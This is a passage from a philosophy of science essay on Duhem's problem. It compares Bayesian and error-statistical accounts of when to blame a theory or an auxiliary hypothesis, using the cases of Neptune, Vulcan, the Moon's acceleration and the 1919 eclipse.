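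A single success is enough to link two previously independent hypotheses. The astronomer who believed Laplace's calculation had credences of 0.996 in T and 0.964 in A. Those figures imply a credence in A of about 0.97 if T is true but only about 0.03 if T is false, since without T the agreement would have needed some other cause. Failures link hypotheses in the opposite way. Dorling noted that after Holt's result, quantum theory and the adequacy of Holt's apparatus were no longer independent, because they could not both be true.

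How much this matters depends on the probabilities. Suppose scientists give T a prior of 0.9, and their credence that an instrument is reliable is 0.95 given that T is true and 0.5 given that T is false. Their overall credence that the instrument is reliable is 0.905. The table compares them with scientists who also give T 0.9 and the instrument's reliability 0.905, but who trust the instrument for reasons unconnected with T.

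| | Trust unconnected with T | Trust partly based on T |
|---|---|---|
| T after N alone | 0.461 | 0.310 |
| A after N alone | 0.488 | 0.345 |
| T after E, with r = 1/50 | 0.883 | 0.469 |
| A after E, with r = 1/50 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| T and A both false after E, with r = 1/50 | 0.098 | 0.521 |

In the second column the probability of T drops below a half, even though hardly any rival can explain E while A is true. The calculation that protected Newton's theory assumed that A would probably be true even if T were false. But if the instrument's good record was one of T's successes, the instrument is quite likely to be faulty if T is false, and then E doesn't count against the rivals. The most probable conclusion is that T and A are both false. So Dorling seems mistaken in thinking that independence does not play a very crucial role.

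Strevens's formula stays correct in such cases because it uses P(A | T) rather than P(A), but users have to supply the right value. Entering P(A) = 0.905, the overall confidence in the instrument, would give 0.461 instead of 0.310.

Dorling's advice to restate A works where scientists have grounds for A that do not involve T. They had such grounds in the case of the Moon, since they could judge the likely effects of winds, tides and rising mountains without deciding whether Newton was exactly right about gravity. But if the only reason to trust an instrument is that its readings have matched the theory, scientists will trust it less once they doubt the theory, however carefully they define what it means for the instrument to work.

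## Replacement assumptions and repeated failures

When scientists drop an auxiliary hypothesis after a failed prediction, they usually replace it with another, A′. In the Moon's case, A′ was only the vague claim that something was affecting the Earth's rotation. Often the replacement is more definite, and scientists propose it precisely because it would explain the failure. Critics then complain, sometimes fairly, that it is ad hoc.

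### Neptune and Vulcan

After William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, astronomers calculated its path from Newton's laws and the pulls of the known planets, but the planet strayed further from that path year by year. Here T is Newton's theory and A is the claim that there is no undiscovered planet near enough to matter. A few astronomers suspected T. Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel, for example, considered in the 1820s whether gravity might act differently on different bodies, but experiments went against the idea. Most astronomers suspected A, and Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently calculated where an unseen planet would have to be. In 1846 Johann Galle received Le Verrier's letter in Berlin and found Neptune that night, within a degree of the predicted position.

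Le Verrier later tried the same approach with Mercury's unexplained motion, proposing in 1859 that an unknown planet, or a group of small bodies, orbited closer to the Sun. That year Edmond Lescarbault, a French doctor and amateur astronomer, reported seeing a small object cross the Sun. After questioning him, Le Verrier announced the discovery of the planet Vulcan in January 1860. Astronomers searched for it for decades, and several thought they had seen it, but nobody could confirm a sighting. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, a review of how people explain away unwelcome evidence, notes that Le Verrier died convinced that Vulcan existed.

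Le Verrier defended the same theory by the same method when he proposed Neptune and when he proposed Vulcan, so a rule under which the first proposal is acceptable and the second is not must be based on some difference between them.

### How probable is the replacement?

Howson and Urbach saw nothing wrong with ad hoc hypotheses as such. In a passage that appears in Conjectures and Refutations' *Howson and Urbach vs Popper* (2018), they give the counterexample of Neptune, which astronomers proposed only to deal with an anomaly and which turned out to exist. They instead judge a replacement assumption by its probability given the evidence. The theory T and the replacement A′ together cannot be more probable than A′ alone, so a theory that can survive only with an improbable replacement is itself improbable.

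The Neptune example is partly a criticism of Karl Popper. Alan Forrester, who writes the blog Conjectures and Refutations, objects that Popper never condemned every hypothesis introduced to save a theory. Popper required only that the addition make the whole system more testable, and the Neptune hypothesis did so because anyone with a good telescope could look for the planet. Forrester is right about Popper, but the Vulcan hypothesis also meets this requirement, so Popper's rule does not separate the two cases either.

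Howson and Urbach's contrasting example was Immanuel Velikovsky's book *Worlds in Collision*, which attributed biblical miracles to giant comets passing close to the Earth. Such comets should have caused upheavals everywhere, but only scattered reports of miracles survive. Velikovsky answered that the events were so terrible that humanity had repressed nearly all memory of them. Improbability alone does not seem to justify dismissing this hypothesis. Strevens (2012), in *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, points out that Neptune was improbable too, since nobody would have bet beforehand on a planet in that particular orbit.

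A calculation with invented numbers shows how such an improbable hypothesis can become nearly certain. Suppose an astronomer gave T a prior of 0.95 and A a prior of 0.8, and spread the remaining 0.2 evenly over 1,000 possible planets with different orbits and masses. Only one of these planets, with a prior of 0.0002, would disturb Uranus in the way astronomers had observed. Suppose also that the chance of exactly these discrepancies was 1 in 10,000 if Newton was wrong. Newton's theory with the right planet then has a weight of 0.95 × 0.0002, or 0.00019, and Newton being wrong has a weight of 0.05 × 0.0001, or 0.000005. The credence in the planet rises from 0.0002 to about 0.97. Strevens explains the jump in the same way: the credence that A loses must pass to its alternatives, and few of them can account for the result. So the astronomer John Herschel, William's son, was not rash to call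 the planet's existence almost as certain as if people had seen it.

The astronomer would have got the same credence in T by assuming only that some undiscovered planet existed. That hypothesis has a prior 1,000 times higher than the specific orbit's, but the actual discrepancies have a probability of only 1 in 1,000 under it. Choosing the orbit after seeing the discrepancies makes them certain, but the chosen orbit has a correspondingly low prior. *Ad Hocness, Accommodation and Consilience* (Wilcox 2023) gives a formal account of this trade-off between priors and likelihoods. Gershman similarly treats "ad hoc" as a label for hypotheses with low priors and high likelihoods, and thinks the priors and likelihoods alone separate good ones from bad.

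### Glorious and desperate rescues

Strevens thinks that the usual Bayesian treatment describes respectable rescues without explaining them. It says that a replacement saves a theory respectably when the theory T keeps its credence and the replacement assumption A′ gains a lot, but that is just what a respectable rescue is. He wanted a way to tell from the priors whether a rescue would be respectable.

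Strevens calls a rescue glorious if A is to blame for the failure, and desperate if T is. On his measure, the refutation multiplies the odds on T by the probability that A is false given T. A rescue is therefore glorious when T starts much more probable than A, and most glorious when T is close to certain. Newton's theory was close to certain in the 1840s, while astronomers thought another planet was a real possibility. In Velikovsky's case, A is the claim that humanity did not collectively forget the comets. If T starts at 0.01 and A at 0.999, the refutation leaves T at about 1 in 100,000. Strevens admits that Velikovsky may have had very different priors, and so may not have been irrational.

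He also gives an intermediate case. The accepted theory of gravity correctly predicts how galaxies move only if they contain large amounts of unseen "dark matter". Most astronomers think the inventory of matter is incomplete, but Mordehai Milgrom proposed changing the theory of gravity at very low accelerations instead, and his colleagues did not regard him as a crank.

By this standard, the Vulcan hypothesis was a glorious rescue in 1859. Astronomers were, if anything, surer of Newton after the discovery of Neptune, and a small planet could easily go unnoticed in the Sun's glare. That seems right about what it was reasonable to believe at the time, and the rescue's failure does not show that Le Verrier reasoned badly. But the standard uses only the priors for T and A, so it does not take into account whether a rival explains the result, as general relativity did by the end of 1915. To include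 rivals, a Bayesian needs the rival ratio r.

His criticism of Howson and Urbach is fair if their test is only an instruction to calculate the posterior. It is weaker against Dorling, whose formulas show what the posterior depends on.

### What a rescue costs

A replacement assumption can pass Howson and Urbach's test even though the failure that prompted it has greatly reduced the odds on the theory. Suppose theory T starts with a probability of 0.9 and can explain a surprising result E only with a replacement A′, which has a probability of 0.1 given T. T's rivals together give E a probability of 0.5. The odds on T then fall to a fifth of their earlier value, from 9 to 9 × 0.1/0.5 = 1.8, and the credence in T falls to 0.64. Since T now needs A′, the credence in A′ is at least 0.64, so A′ is more probable than not.

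*On Not Counting the Cost* (2014) defines ad hocness by this loss, which arises when T has to take on an auxiliary that was improbable given T and its rivals do not. The paper therefore rejects the requirement that the probability of T or A′ must end up at 0.5 or below before the replacement counts as ad hoc. It also distinguishes a hypothesis that lowers the probability of T from the bad reasoning of someone who adopts such a hypothesis and treats T as if it were as probable as before. This distinction is useful because a scientist may knowingly accept the lower probability and still be right to favour T.

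Gershman points out that Strevens's simplified formula for the posterior in effect gives E a probability of 1 once A is false, which can understate how much E counts against T. The assumption is reasonable if every alternative to A would produce E. But someone who looks for an excuse after seeing E will nearly always find one that fits, and that does not show that T made E certain. Dorling avoided this mistake by giving the Moon's acceleration a probability of only 0.05 on the hypothesis that something was affecting the Earth's rotation.

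Evidence from elsewhere can also count against the replacement. Schindler's *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses* describes a prominent view that a hypothesis is ad hoc if it has no independent empirical support, though he prefers a different account. James Hawthorne's *An Epistemic Advantage of Drawing on Well-Supported Auxiliary Hypotheses*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, works out how much such evidence matters. Suppose that T with A′ makes E 100 times more probable than a rival theory with A does, but that other evidence makes A′ 1,000 times less probable than A. If T and the rival are otherwise equally plausible, T with A′ is ten times less probable than the rival with A.

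There was no independent evidence for Neptune until Galle observed it, and none was ever found for Vulcan. Suppose that, after learning of Mercury's anomalous motion, an astronomer had a credence of 0.6 in Newton's theory with Vulcan, 0.25 in Newton's theory with some other unseen matter near the Sun, and 0.15 in Newton being wrong. If each search had an even chance of finding Vulcan if it existed, then after three unsuccessful searches the credence in Vulcan would be 0.16, and the credence in Newton's theory would have fallen from 0.85 to 0.68. The loss is limited because a ring of small bodies would have escaped such searches. If astronomers had ruled out other unseen matter too, the credence in Newton's theory would have fallen to about 0.33.

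### Progress and degeneration as probabilities

To put Lakatos's progressive changes into Bayesian terms, let F be a new fact that T predicts with the help of A′. Once scientists have observed both E and F:

o'(T) = o(T) × [P(E | T) / P(E | not-T)] × [P(F | T, E) / P(F | not-T, E)]

The ratio for E measures how much the failure, together with the replacement of the assumption, lowers the odds on T, and the ratio for F measures how much the replacement's new prediction raises them. With the last section's numbers, the ratio for E is 0.2, which lowers the credence in T from 0.9 to 0.64. If F is certain given T and E, and has a probability of 0.05 on the rivals, observing F multiplies the odds by 20. The odds then rise from 1.8 to 36 and the credence in T rises to 0.97, which is higher than before the failure. If A′ predicts nothing new, the credence stays at 0.64. If F does not appear, A′ is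 false and T needs another replacement assumption.

The discovery of Neptune produced a large gain. An undiscovered planet has at most a 1 in 180 chance of lying within a degree of a given point on the ecliptic (the strip of sky where the planets move) by luck. If Newton's theory with an unseen planet gave Le Verrier an even chance of getting that close, the discovery multiplied that theory's odds by at least 90 against rivals that explained Uranus's orbit without an unseen planet. It did not change the odds against rivals that also allowed for one. General relativity accounts for Neptune just as well as Newton's theory does, so the discovery was no reason to expect Newton's theory to be right about Mercury.

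The translation preserves Lakatos's demand for an occasional success and his low opinion of changes that only accommodate failures, but not his practice of judging a programme by its own changes. If Newtonians had done no more than blame the Earth's rotation for the Moon's missing 4 arcseconds, they would have been accommodating a known failure. Yet the failure lowered the programme's standing by a factor of only 0.97, because nearly all its rivals needed the same excuse. Conversely, a successful new prediction gains a programme nothing if its rivals made the same prediction.

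### Does a new fact count for more?

Whether new facts deserve extra weight is an old dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* traces it to eighteenth- and nineteenth-century arguments over hypotheses about unobservable things. Critics pointed out that scientists could adjust these hypotheses to fit any data. John Herschel and the philosopher William Whewell defended them by stressing that some also predicted phenomena nobody had yet observed.

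Under Bayes' rule, the probability of F on T is the same whether someone observed F before or after T was invented. The support F gives T depends instead on how much freedom T's supporters had to adjust it. Suppose one theory contains an adjustable number with 100 equally likely settings, each predicting a different result, and another theory has no adjustable number and predicts the result that occurs. The result favours the inflexible theory by 100 to 1, even if everybody knew the result in advance. Strevens thinks this explains the suspicion of accommodation, since the result supports a particular setting of the number but not the theory in general. Once scientists have fixed the setting, however, the theory can make exact predictions about other results. The sightings of Uranus fixed Neptune's orbit, so Galle's observation tested a hypothesis that Le Verrier was no longer free to adjust.

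He also argues that a theory deserves credit for explaining facts it was built to explain. Einstein designed special relativity partly to treat moving magnets and moving coils alike, and Darwin wanted his theory to explain where species come from. Both theories rightly got credit for succeeding.

A Bayesian can give a new fact extra weight, but only indirectly. Outsiders often cannot tell how much scientists adjusted a theory to make it fit, and a successful prediction is good evidence that they adjusted it little. In *Howson on Novel Prediction*, Hudson describes Howson and Urbach's view of this extra weight as largely negative. He rejects one of Howson's arguments for extra weight, but makes a different case for it using a formalism that Howson developed with Allan Franklin.

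Bayesians must solve the problem of old evidence to give known facts any weight. Without a solution, Mercury's motion would be no evidence for general relativity, which is absurd. Howson and Urbach's answer was much like Dorling's for the Moon, but Howson eventually lost confidence in the whole approach. Error Statistics' *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* (2017) quotes him calling the problem "deceptively simple but actually intractable" for the subjective theory.

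### A run of failures

Scientists in a programme usually face many failures, not just one. Suppose T starts at 0.9, and each failure involves a fresh auxiliary hypothesis with a prior of 0.6, independent of T and of the other auxiliaries. Suppose also that when an auxiliary is false, the result is as probable on T as on its rivals, and that r is the same every time. On Dorling's formula, each failure divides the odds on T by 1 + 1.5r, so after n failures they are:

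9 / (1 + 1.5r)ⁿ

The table gives the credence in T.

| Failures | r = 1/50 | r = 1/10 | r = 1/2 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.897 | 0.887 | 0.837 | 0.783 |
| 3 | 0.892 | 0.855 | 0.627 | 0.366 |
| 5 | 0.886 | 0.817 | 0.354 | 0.084 |
| 10 | 0.870 | 0.690 | 0.032 | 0.001 |

With r at 1/50, ten failures lower the credence in T only to 0.87, and it would take 75 to bring it below a half. With r at 1/2, four failures bring it below a half, and five lower it to about 0.35.

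The results count against T's rivals almost as much as against T, so the left-hand column favours T less than it seems to. If T is true, all ten auxiliaries must be false, which has a prior probability of 0.4 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 10,000. But the rivals can hardly explain the results either unless the same auxiliaries are false.

Suppose a programme has five failures with r at 1/50, and then its rivals improve and r rises to 1/2. The first five failures lower the credence in T from 0.9 to 0.886, and the next three lower it to 0.59, even if the programme's scientists make excuses just as good as before. In this sense, a programme degenerates when its rivals begin to predict its failures.

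With r still at 1/2 and the chance of matching a prediction by luck still 1 in 20, a success multiplies the odds on T by about 18, and five failures divide them by about 16. One success in every six tests is therefore enough to keep the credence in T from falling.

### What the failures have in common

The calculation also assumes that the failures are independent of one another even if T is false. For r to stay at 1/50 through ten failures, a different group of rivals, holding 2 per cent of the total credence in rivals, has to account for each one. Suppose instead that a single group, with an initial credence of 0.002, predicts every failure. T and the other rivals need a false auxiliary each time, so each failure multiplies their credence by 0.4 relative to the group's. After ten failures, the ratio of the group's credence to T's has grown by a factor of more than 9,000.

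| Failures | T, if different rivals expect each failure | T, if the same rivals expect every failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.897 | 0.897 |
| 3 | 0.892 | 0.874 |
| 5 | 0.886 | 0.754 |
| 7 | 0.880 | 0.406 |
| 10 | 0.870 | 0.045 |

After three failures, the two columns are still similar. Someone who judged each failure separately, with r at 1/50, would conclude each time that it hardly mattered, and after ten failures would have badly underestimated their combined effect. This limits Dorling's claim that confidence in a theory can survive a long succession of failures. The claim holds for unrelated failures, but if a single rival could explain all of them, scientists need to assess them together.

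A common cause can also protect T. If the scientists used one badly calibrated instrument in all the tests, only one assumption has to be false, instead of five, to reconcile T with the failures. If half the credence in rivals belongs to theories that predict the whole series, the five failures count as a single failure with r at 1/2, and T stays at 0.84 instead of dropping to 0.35.

Scientists may also learn from a run of failures that their auxiliaries are less reliable than they thought. The less they trust their auxiliaries, the less any test can change their credence in T. For example, if they lower the prior for the next auxiliary from 0.6 to 0.2, another failure with r = 1/2 divides the odds on T by only 1.125 instead of 1.75. A success multiplies the odds by about 5 instead of 18, since it might easily be luck.

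## Testing the suspected assumption separately

Scientists who stop trusting an auxiliary hypothesis can often test it on its own instead of only lowering their credence in it. Mayo thinks that this is how scientists really solve Duhem's problem, and that their opinion of T should play no part in it. Her approach, which she calls error statistics, uses probabilities to describe how often a test procedure would mislead its users, rather than how strongly they should believe a hypothesis.

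### Severe tests

Mayo accepts Duhem's comparison of the physicist to a doctor, but points out that a doctor can test a patient for strep throat without listing every other illness that might explain the symptoms or deciding how probable each one is. Scientists can likewise ask separately whether their data are sound and whether some outside factor interfered.

On her definition, a hypothesis passes a severe test if the result fits it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit had the hypothesis been false. In one of her examples, researchers find more lung cancer among people exposed to a substance than among others. If the substance were harmless, chance would produce an excess this large in only 1 per cent of such studies, so the hypothesis that it is harmful has passed a severe test. The 1 per cent is how often the procedure would raise a false alarm if the substance were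 harmless, not the probability that the substance is harmless.

Now suppose the lung cancer rates turn out the same, and the researchers look through twenty other illnesses until one shows an equally striking excess. If the substance is harmless and the illnesses are unrelated, they have an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one, so this test is much less severe than the first study's, even though the result may look as impressive. They might instead explain the equal cancer rates by suggesting that the exposed people had taken more vitamins, which made up for the harm. Researchers can usually find an excuse like that whether or not the substance is harmful, so the fact that it fits the data is poor evidence of harm.

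To blame A for a failed prediction, scientists need A to fail a test that it would probably have passed if it were true. Mayo distinguishes having such evidence against A from merely lacking good evidence for it. Scientists who only lack good evidence for A should not blame T, but they have no grounds for blaming A either.

Mayo thinks that the astronomers who studied the Moon's acceleration were in this position. Dorling's prior of 0.6 for A suggests that nobody had tested A severely, which is enough to explain why they did not turn against Newton. But his posterior of 0.003 for A means they could be almost certain that something was affecting the Earth's rotation on the basis of only a mismatch and a high opinion of Newton. She thinks this claims too much and that they should have left A open until somebody measured the effect of the tides or some other influence.

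### Two telescopes at Sobral

The 1919 eclipse is a good case for comparing Dorling and Mayo because both discuss it. Two British expeditions photographed stars close to the Sun during the eclipse to measure how much the Sun bends their light. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020) report in *The 1919 Eclipse Results That Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors* that general relativity predicted a deflection of 1.75 arcseconds at the Sun's edge. Astronomers also considered a deflection half as large, 0.87 arcseconds, which they called Newtonian, and no deflection at all. *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (2019) explains that the expeditions' leaders, Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington, chose to credit the half-deflection to Newton. Einstein had predicted it himself before he finished general relativity.

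Eddington went to the island of Principe, off West Africa, where cloud hid most of the stars. The other party went to Sobral in Brazil and had clear weather and two telescopes, one with a 4-inch lens and a larger one called an astrographic, which had a wide field of view. Kennefick (2007), in *Not Only Because of Theory*, gives the results, along with those of a team that remeasured the Sobral photographs for Einstein's centenary in 1979:

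| Telescope | Deflection reported after the eclipse | Deflection remeasured in 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch | 1.98 ± 0.18 | 1.90 ± 0.11 |
| Sobral, astrographic | 0.93 | 1.55 ± 0.34 |
| Principe, astrographic | 1.61 | photographs apparently lost |

(*The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014) gives the 4-inch result as 1.98 ± 0.12. The smaller margin is a "probable error", which has only an even chance of covering the true value.)

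The 4-inch result is about six standard errors above the Newtonian figure, so random measurement errors could hardly have produced it if Newton was right. But the larger telescope's figure was close to Newton's, and the expedition left that figure out of its conclusion.

Dorling treats the two Sobral telescopes as a pair of conflicting crucial experiments. T is general relativity, and A is the claim that both telescopes worked as they should. Since their results contradict each other, A is false whichever theory is right. The comparison between Einstein and Newton therefore depends only on how well each theory explains the results given some fault:

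odds on Einstein against Newton after E = odds before × P(E | Einstein, not-A) / P(E | Newton, not-A)

If Einstein was right, the larger telescope must have gone wrong. Dorling says the Sun's heat could easily have distorted its mirror, which would have moved the star images towards the positions Newton's theory predicted, or past them. If Newton was right, the smaller telescope must have gone wrong in the opposite direction, and nobody could think of a cause for that. Dorling therefore takes the ratio to be very large, though he gives no numbers. If the fault that Einstein's theory required had a probability of 1 in 10, and the fault that Newton's required had a probability of 1 in 1,000, the ratio would be 100. An astronomer who started at 9 to 1 against Einstein would then end at about 11 to 1 in favour.

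The astronomers had some direct evidence at the time that the larger mirror had distorted, though Dorling thought they had none. Mayo quotes the observers' notes, which record that at three in the morning on 30 May, hours after the eclipse, they developed four of the photographs and found a serious change of focus. Each telescope lay flat, and a moving mirror reflected the sky into it. The observers attributed the change of focus to the mirror expanding unevenly in the Sun's heat. They suspected the instrument before anyone knew what deflection it would give, so the suspicion was not an excuse invented to protect Einstein.

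Mayo relies on this evidence. A loss of focus can change a photograph's scale, which moves the stars outwards from the centre, as gravity does. Astronomers can tell the two effects apart if they have good images of many stars, because a change of scale moves the outermost stars most, while gravity moves the innermost stars most. Mayo argues that the photographs from the larger telescope did not allow the astronomers to determine the scale precisely enough. She concludes that the hypothesis of a distorted mirror passed a severe test and that opinions of Einstein were irrelevant.

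The history supports her claim about opinions. Kennefick shows that Dyson's team at Greenwich, not Eddington, decided to reject the photographs. Eddington already believed in general relativity, but Dyson was sceptical and later wrote that the result was "contrary to my expectations". Earman and Glymour (1980), who accused Eddington of bias, found no evidence that many British physicists had become more favourable to the theory before 1919. They also argued that the rejected data were as good as the rest, but Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody reanalysed the measurements and concluded that Earman and Glymour's analysis was wrong. Eddington even objected when Dyson's draft averaged the two Sobral results to get 1.83, very close to Einstein's prediction. He thought it arbitrary to improve the agreement by including a result that plainly disagreed.

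The historical record gives less support to the claim that the astronomers had located the fault. Dyson and his colleagues wrote that it was hard to say whether the heat had changed the scale or merely blurred the images. They worked out the scale and the deflection together from the same blurred photographs and got 0.93. When they assumed that the scale had changed only by the small amount they could calculate in advance, they got 1.52. The larger telescope's result therefore depended on an assumption they could not check. By Mayo's distinction, that was a good reason not to count the result against Einstein, but it was not positive evidence that a distorted mirror had produced the low figure.

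The people who remeasured the photographs in 1979 could check the scale much better, partly because they measured each star's position in two directions, while the Greenwich team had measured only one. Their figure of 1.55 is close to 1.52, so the scale had probably changed little. Andrew Murray, who initiated the work, thought the problem was less the images than how the Greenwich team had worked out the scale. Dorling and Mayo were therefore right that the larger telescope's result was faulty, but probably wrong about the cause. The distorted mirror blurred the images but does not seem to have moved them to the positions Newton's theory predicted. The astronomers then made too large a correction for the blurring.

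Later expeditions tried to test the doubtful assumption separately. During the eclipse, many photographed a different group of stars, far enough from the Sun for its gravity to make little difference, and used those photographs to determine the scale.

### Saving Newton from the eclipse

Newton's supporters also had to explain a failure, because the accepted results were about twice what his theory allowed. Mayo describes several attempts to blame something other than gravity. In one, the physicist Anderson suggested that the Moon's shadow had cooled the air, which then bent the light like a lens. Critics replied that this would have required a sharp drop in temperature that nobody had observed, and that the effect would still have been far too small. Mayo calls this a blocking strategy, in which the critics had to show only that such cooling could not have produced these results, not that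 it was improbable.

She thinks that a Bayesian could not have objected to one of Newton's defenders, the physicist Oliver Lodge. Lodge believed that an invisible medium called the ether filled space, and that he could communicate through it with his dead son. On Dorling's formulas, someone with Lodge's commitments could stay almost as confident in Newton after the eclipse, but only if he gave Einstein's theory an extremely low prior. Suppose he had the astronomers' credences from the Moon's case, 0.9 in Newton and 0.6 that no outside factor was at work, and thought that an outside factor had a 1 in 20 chance of producing the right deflection. If he gave Einstein's theory a credence of 1 in 10,000, his credence in Newton would fall only to 0.897. With a credence of 1 in 20 in Einstein's theory, his credence in Newton would fall to 0.36.

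Blocking would not have moved Lodge much either. If critics had ruled out enough outside factors to lower his credence that one existed from 0.4 to 0.02 before he took account of the eclipse, he would still have ended with a credence of 0.82 in Newton's theory. A Bayesian can say that almost nobody should have had such a low opinion of Einstein's theory in 1919, when it had already explained the motion of Mercury, but that criticism of Lodge's prior does not follow from Bayes' rule.

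### Holt and Clauser

Dorling's other pair of conflicting experiments were Holt's and Clauser's tests of quantum theory. His credence in the theory falls from 0.45 to 0.14 after Holt's result, then rises to 0.89 after Clauser's. Holt's failure to find the predicted correlations cut the odds on quantum theory to a fifth, and Clauser's positive result multiplied them by 50.5. Together the results raise the odds about tenfold, whatever the starting credence.

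An error statistician would rank the two experiments in the same order. Holt had a 20 per cent chance of finding nothing even if quantum theory was true, so his result was only a moderately severe test of the rivals. Quantum theory passed a much more severe test in Clauser's experiment, because he had only a 1 per cent chance of seeing correlations by accident if the theory was false. Mayo would still want the 20 per cent figure to come from calibrating the apparatus, not from Holt's confidence in it.

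The approaches lead to different conclusions about Holt's apparatus. By Dorling's calculation, the credence that it was sensitive enough drops from 0.8 to 0.086 after both experiments. But Dorling also reports that Clauser examined the apparatus, found nothing wrong with it, and got the same result when he used it himself. Mayo would conclude that nobody yet had grounds for blaming the apparatus. A Bayesian should take the inspection into account too, but it need not change much. If Clauser had an even chance of spotting a fault, finding none lowers the credence in a fault from 0.91 to 0.84, and the credence in quantum theory from 0.89 to 0.82. Getting the same result again with the same apparatus makes no further difference, because it was to be expected whether the apparatus was too crude or the rivals were right.

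### Severity and likelihood

Since severity and likelihood ratios rank Holt's and Clauser's experiments alike, a Bayesian may reply that a severe test is one with a favourable likelihood ratio. On this view, even the Moon's acceleration was a severe test. On Dorling's figures, the acceleration had a probability of 0.05 if something was affecting the Earth's rotation. If nothing was, the acceleration could happen only if Newton was wrong, and its probability was 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. The acceleration therefore favoured the hypothesis that something was affecting the Earth's rotation by 500 to 1.

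Mayo answers that these numbers already depend on the astronomer's opinions. The 1 in 10,000 is so low partly because the astronomer is 90 per cent sure of Newton and partly because of a guess about all the other possible theories, which is the catch-all problem again. She considers instead the procedure of blaming A whenever one trusts T and knows of no plausible rival that predicts the result. Anyone who follows it will blame the wrong hypothesis if T is false and A is true, as Le Verrier did when he explained Mercury's motion by unseen matter near the Sun. The same reasoning gave the right answer for Uranus and for the Moon. Three cases are too few to estimate the procedure's error rate, but they show that 0.003 is not an error rate.

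Unlike the likelihood ratio, Mayo's notion of severity also depends on how researchers came by their results. In the example of the twenty illnesses, the excess has the same likelihood ratio as it would if the researchers had looked for only that illness. A Bayesian can still discount it, because a link to an illness that nobody suspected has a lower prior. But if the researchers report all twenty comparisons, and the illness was as plausible a candidate as lung cancer, most Bayesians will treat the two excesses alike. Mayo will not, because a search through twenty illnesses is much more likely to produce a false alarm than a test for one.

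Howson thought that scientists want to know how probable a hypothesis is, and that error statistics gives the wrong answer. Mayo restated his example in terms of a college entrance test. Every student who is ready for college passes it, and so do 5 per cent of those who are not. In a certain population, only 1 student in 1,000 is ready. Mary is chosen at random from this population and passes. Out of 100,000 such students, 100 are ready and pass, while 4,995 pass without being ready, so the probability that Mary is not ready is 0.98.

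Mayo objects that this method gives the same verdict whether Mary passes or fails, so she never had a chance to prove the verdict wrong. If she had come from a population in which half the students were ready, the same performance on the same test would have made it 95 per cent probable that she was ready.

Howson's figure is right for someone who has to bet on Mary and knows nothing else about her. Mayo is right that Mary's pass is evidence that she is ready, and a Bayesian would agree, since the pass multiplies the odds that she is ready by 20. The risk is in reporting the 0.98 as though the test had shown it. Dorling's posterior of 0.003 for A can be misread in the same way, because much of it comes from what astronomers already thought of Newton.

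### Likelihoods without priors

The philosopher Elliott Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, tries to do without the priors while keeping the likelihoods. In his main example, Newman tests positive for tuberculosis, but nobody knows which of two companies made the test kit. One company's kit gives a positive result for 997 of every 1,000 people with the disease and 2 of every 1,000 without it. For the other company's kit, the figures are 990 and 5.

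If Newman used the first kit, the result favours his having tuberculosis by 997 to 2, and if he used the second, by 990 to 5. So it is strong evidence about Newman whichever kit he used, but hardly any evidence about the kit. If he has the disease, it favours the first kit by 997 to 990, and if he does not, it favours the second by 5 to 2. A single result can therefore be strong evidence about the hypothesis and weak evidence about the auxiliary, and showing this requires no prior probability for either. Sober takes this to refute the view, which he traces to Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. Quine, that evidence must bear on the two alike.

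Dorling's likelihoods for the Moon's acceleration show a similar pattern:

| | Nothing much affects the Earth's rotation | Something does |
|---|---|---|
| Newton is right | 0 | 0.05 |
| Newton is wrong | 0.001 | 0.05 |

In both rows the observation favours an outside influence, by 50 to 1 if Newton is wrong and conclusively if he is right. In the right-hand column it favours neither side of the dispute about Newton. So Dorling's conclusion that A deserves more suspicion than T does not depend on his prior of 0.9 for Newton, and in this respect Mayo's criticism goes too far. The conclusion still depends on the figure of 0.001, which Sober would not accept either. He wants each combination to give the result a definite probability, and "Newton is wrong" covers too many theories to do so. Astronomers would have to fill in the bottom row separately for each rival theory that somebody had worked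 out.

This limits how much his method can help. Sober thinks that philosophers have no duty to tell scientists whether to look for a new auxiliary or a new theory, and that nothing in the observations of Uranus and Mercury showed that the two planets needed different treatment. He also describes cases in which the evidence cannot favor one explanation over another because both fit it equally well. If a surveyor's instruments show that the angles of a triangle add up to more than 180 degrees, one can conclude either that space is curved or that space is flat and a universal force distorts every instrument.

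Sober's kits also help answer the objection to Mayo that any separate test of A relies on further assumptions, so that Duhem's problem comes back. The companies tried their kits on people whose tuberculosis status they already knew. Galileo likewise tried his telescope on ships' flags and distant inscriptions, which he could check by other means, before he turned it on Jupiter, though Sober admits that going from ships to planets was a bold step. Scientists can often settle whether an instrument works by trying it on cases where the disputed theory makes no difference. Where they have no such cases, Mayo's advice is much harder to follow.

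### Where the advice differs

Dietrich and Honenberger distinguish the logical form of Duhem's problem from the epistemic form. The disagreement is about the epistemic form, since nobody here claims to solve the logical one. The approaches differ over what further information a scientist may use. Dorling allows opinions about T, while Mayo allows only the results of tests that could have exposed the error in question.

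Dorling and Mayo would both tell a scientist to test the suspected assumption, A, if a good test is available. If none is available and someone must decide at once how far to rely on Newton's theory, Dorling's method gives them a probability they can use directly in the decision, whereas Mayo would say only that the evidence does not yet show whether the theory or A is at fault.

Mayo and a Bayesian can also disagree after the test. Suppose astronomers in the 1850s had measured the influences on the Earth's rotation, using a method that gave the wrong answer 1 time in 20, and had found them too small to matter, as A says. Mayo would count this as a fairly severe test that A had passed, and would start looking for the error in Newton's theory, T, or in the observations of the Moon. An astronomer with Dorling's credences would mostly suspect the new measurement. The credence in A would rise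 from 0.003 to only 0.05, and the credence in T would fall from 0.897 to 0.85. A second, independent measurement with the same outcome would lower the credence in T to 0.43.

Most of that reluctance comes from the estimate that hardly any rival could explain the Moon's acceleration. If the rivals had explained it as easily with A true as with A false (r = 1), a single measurement would have raised credence in A to 0.74 and lowered credence in Newton's theory to 0.23. Astronomers who distrusted the estimate therefore had good reason to give the separate test more weight than Dorling's figures imply.

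## Believing a hard core and choosing to work on it

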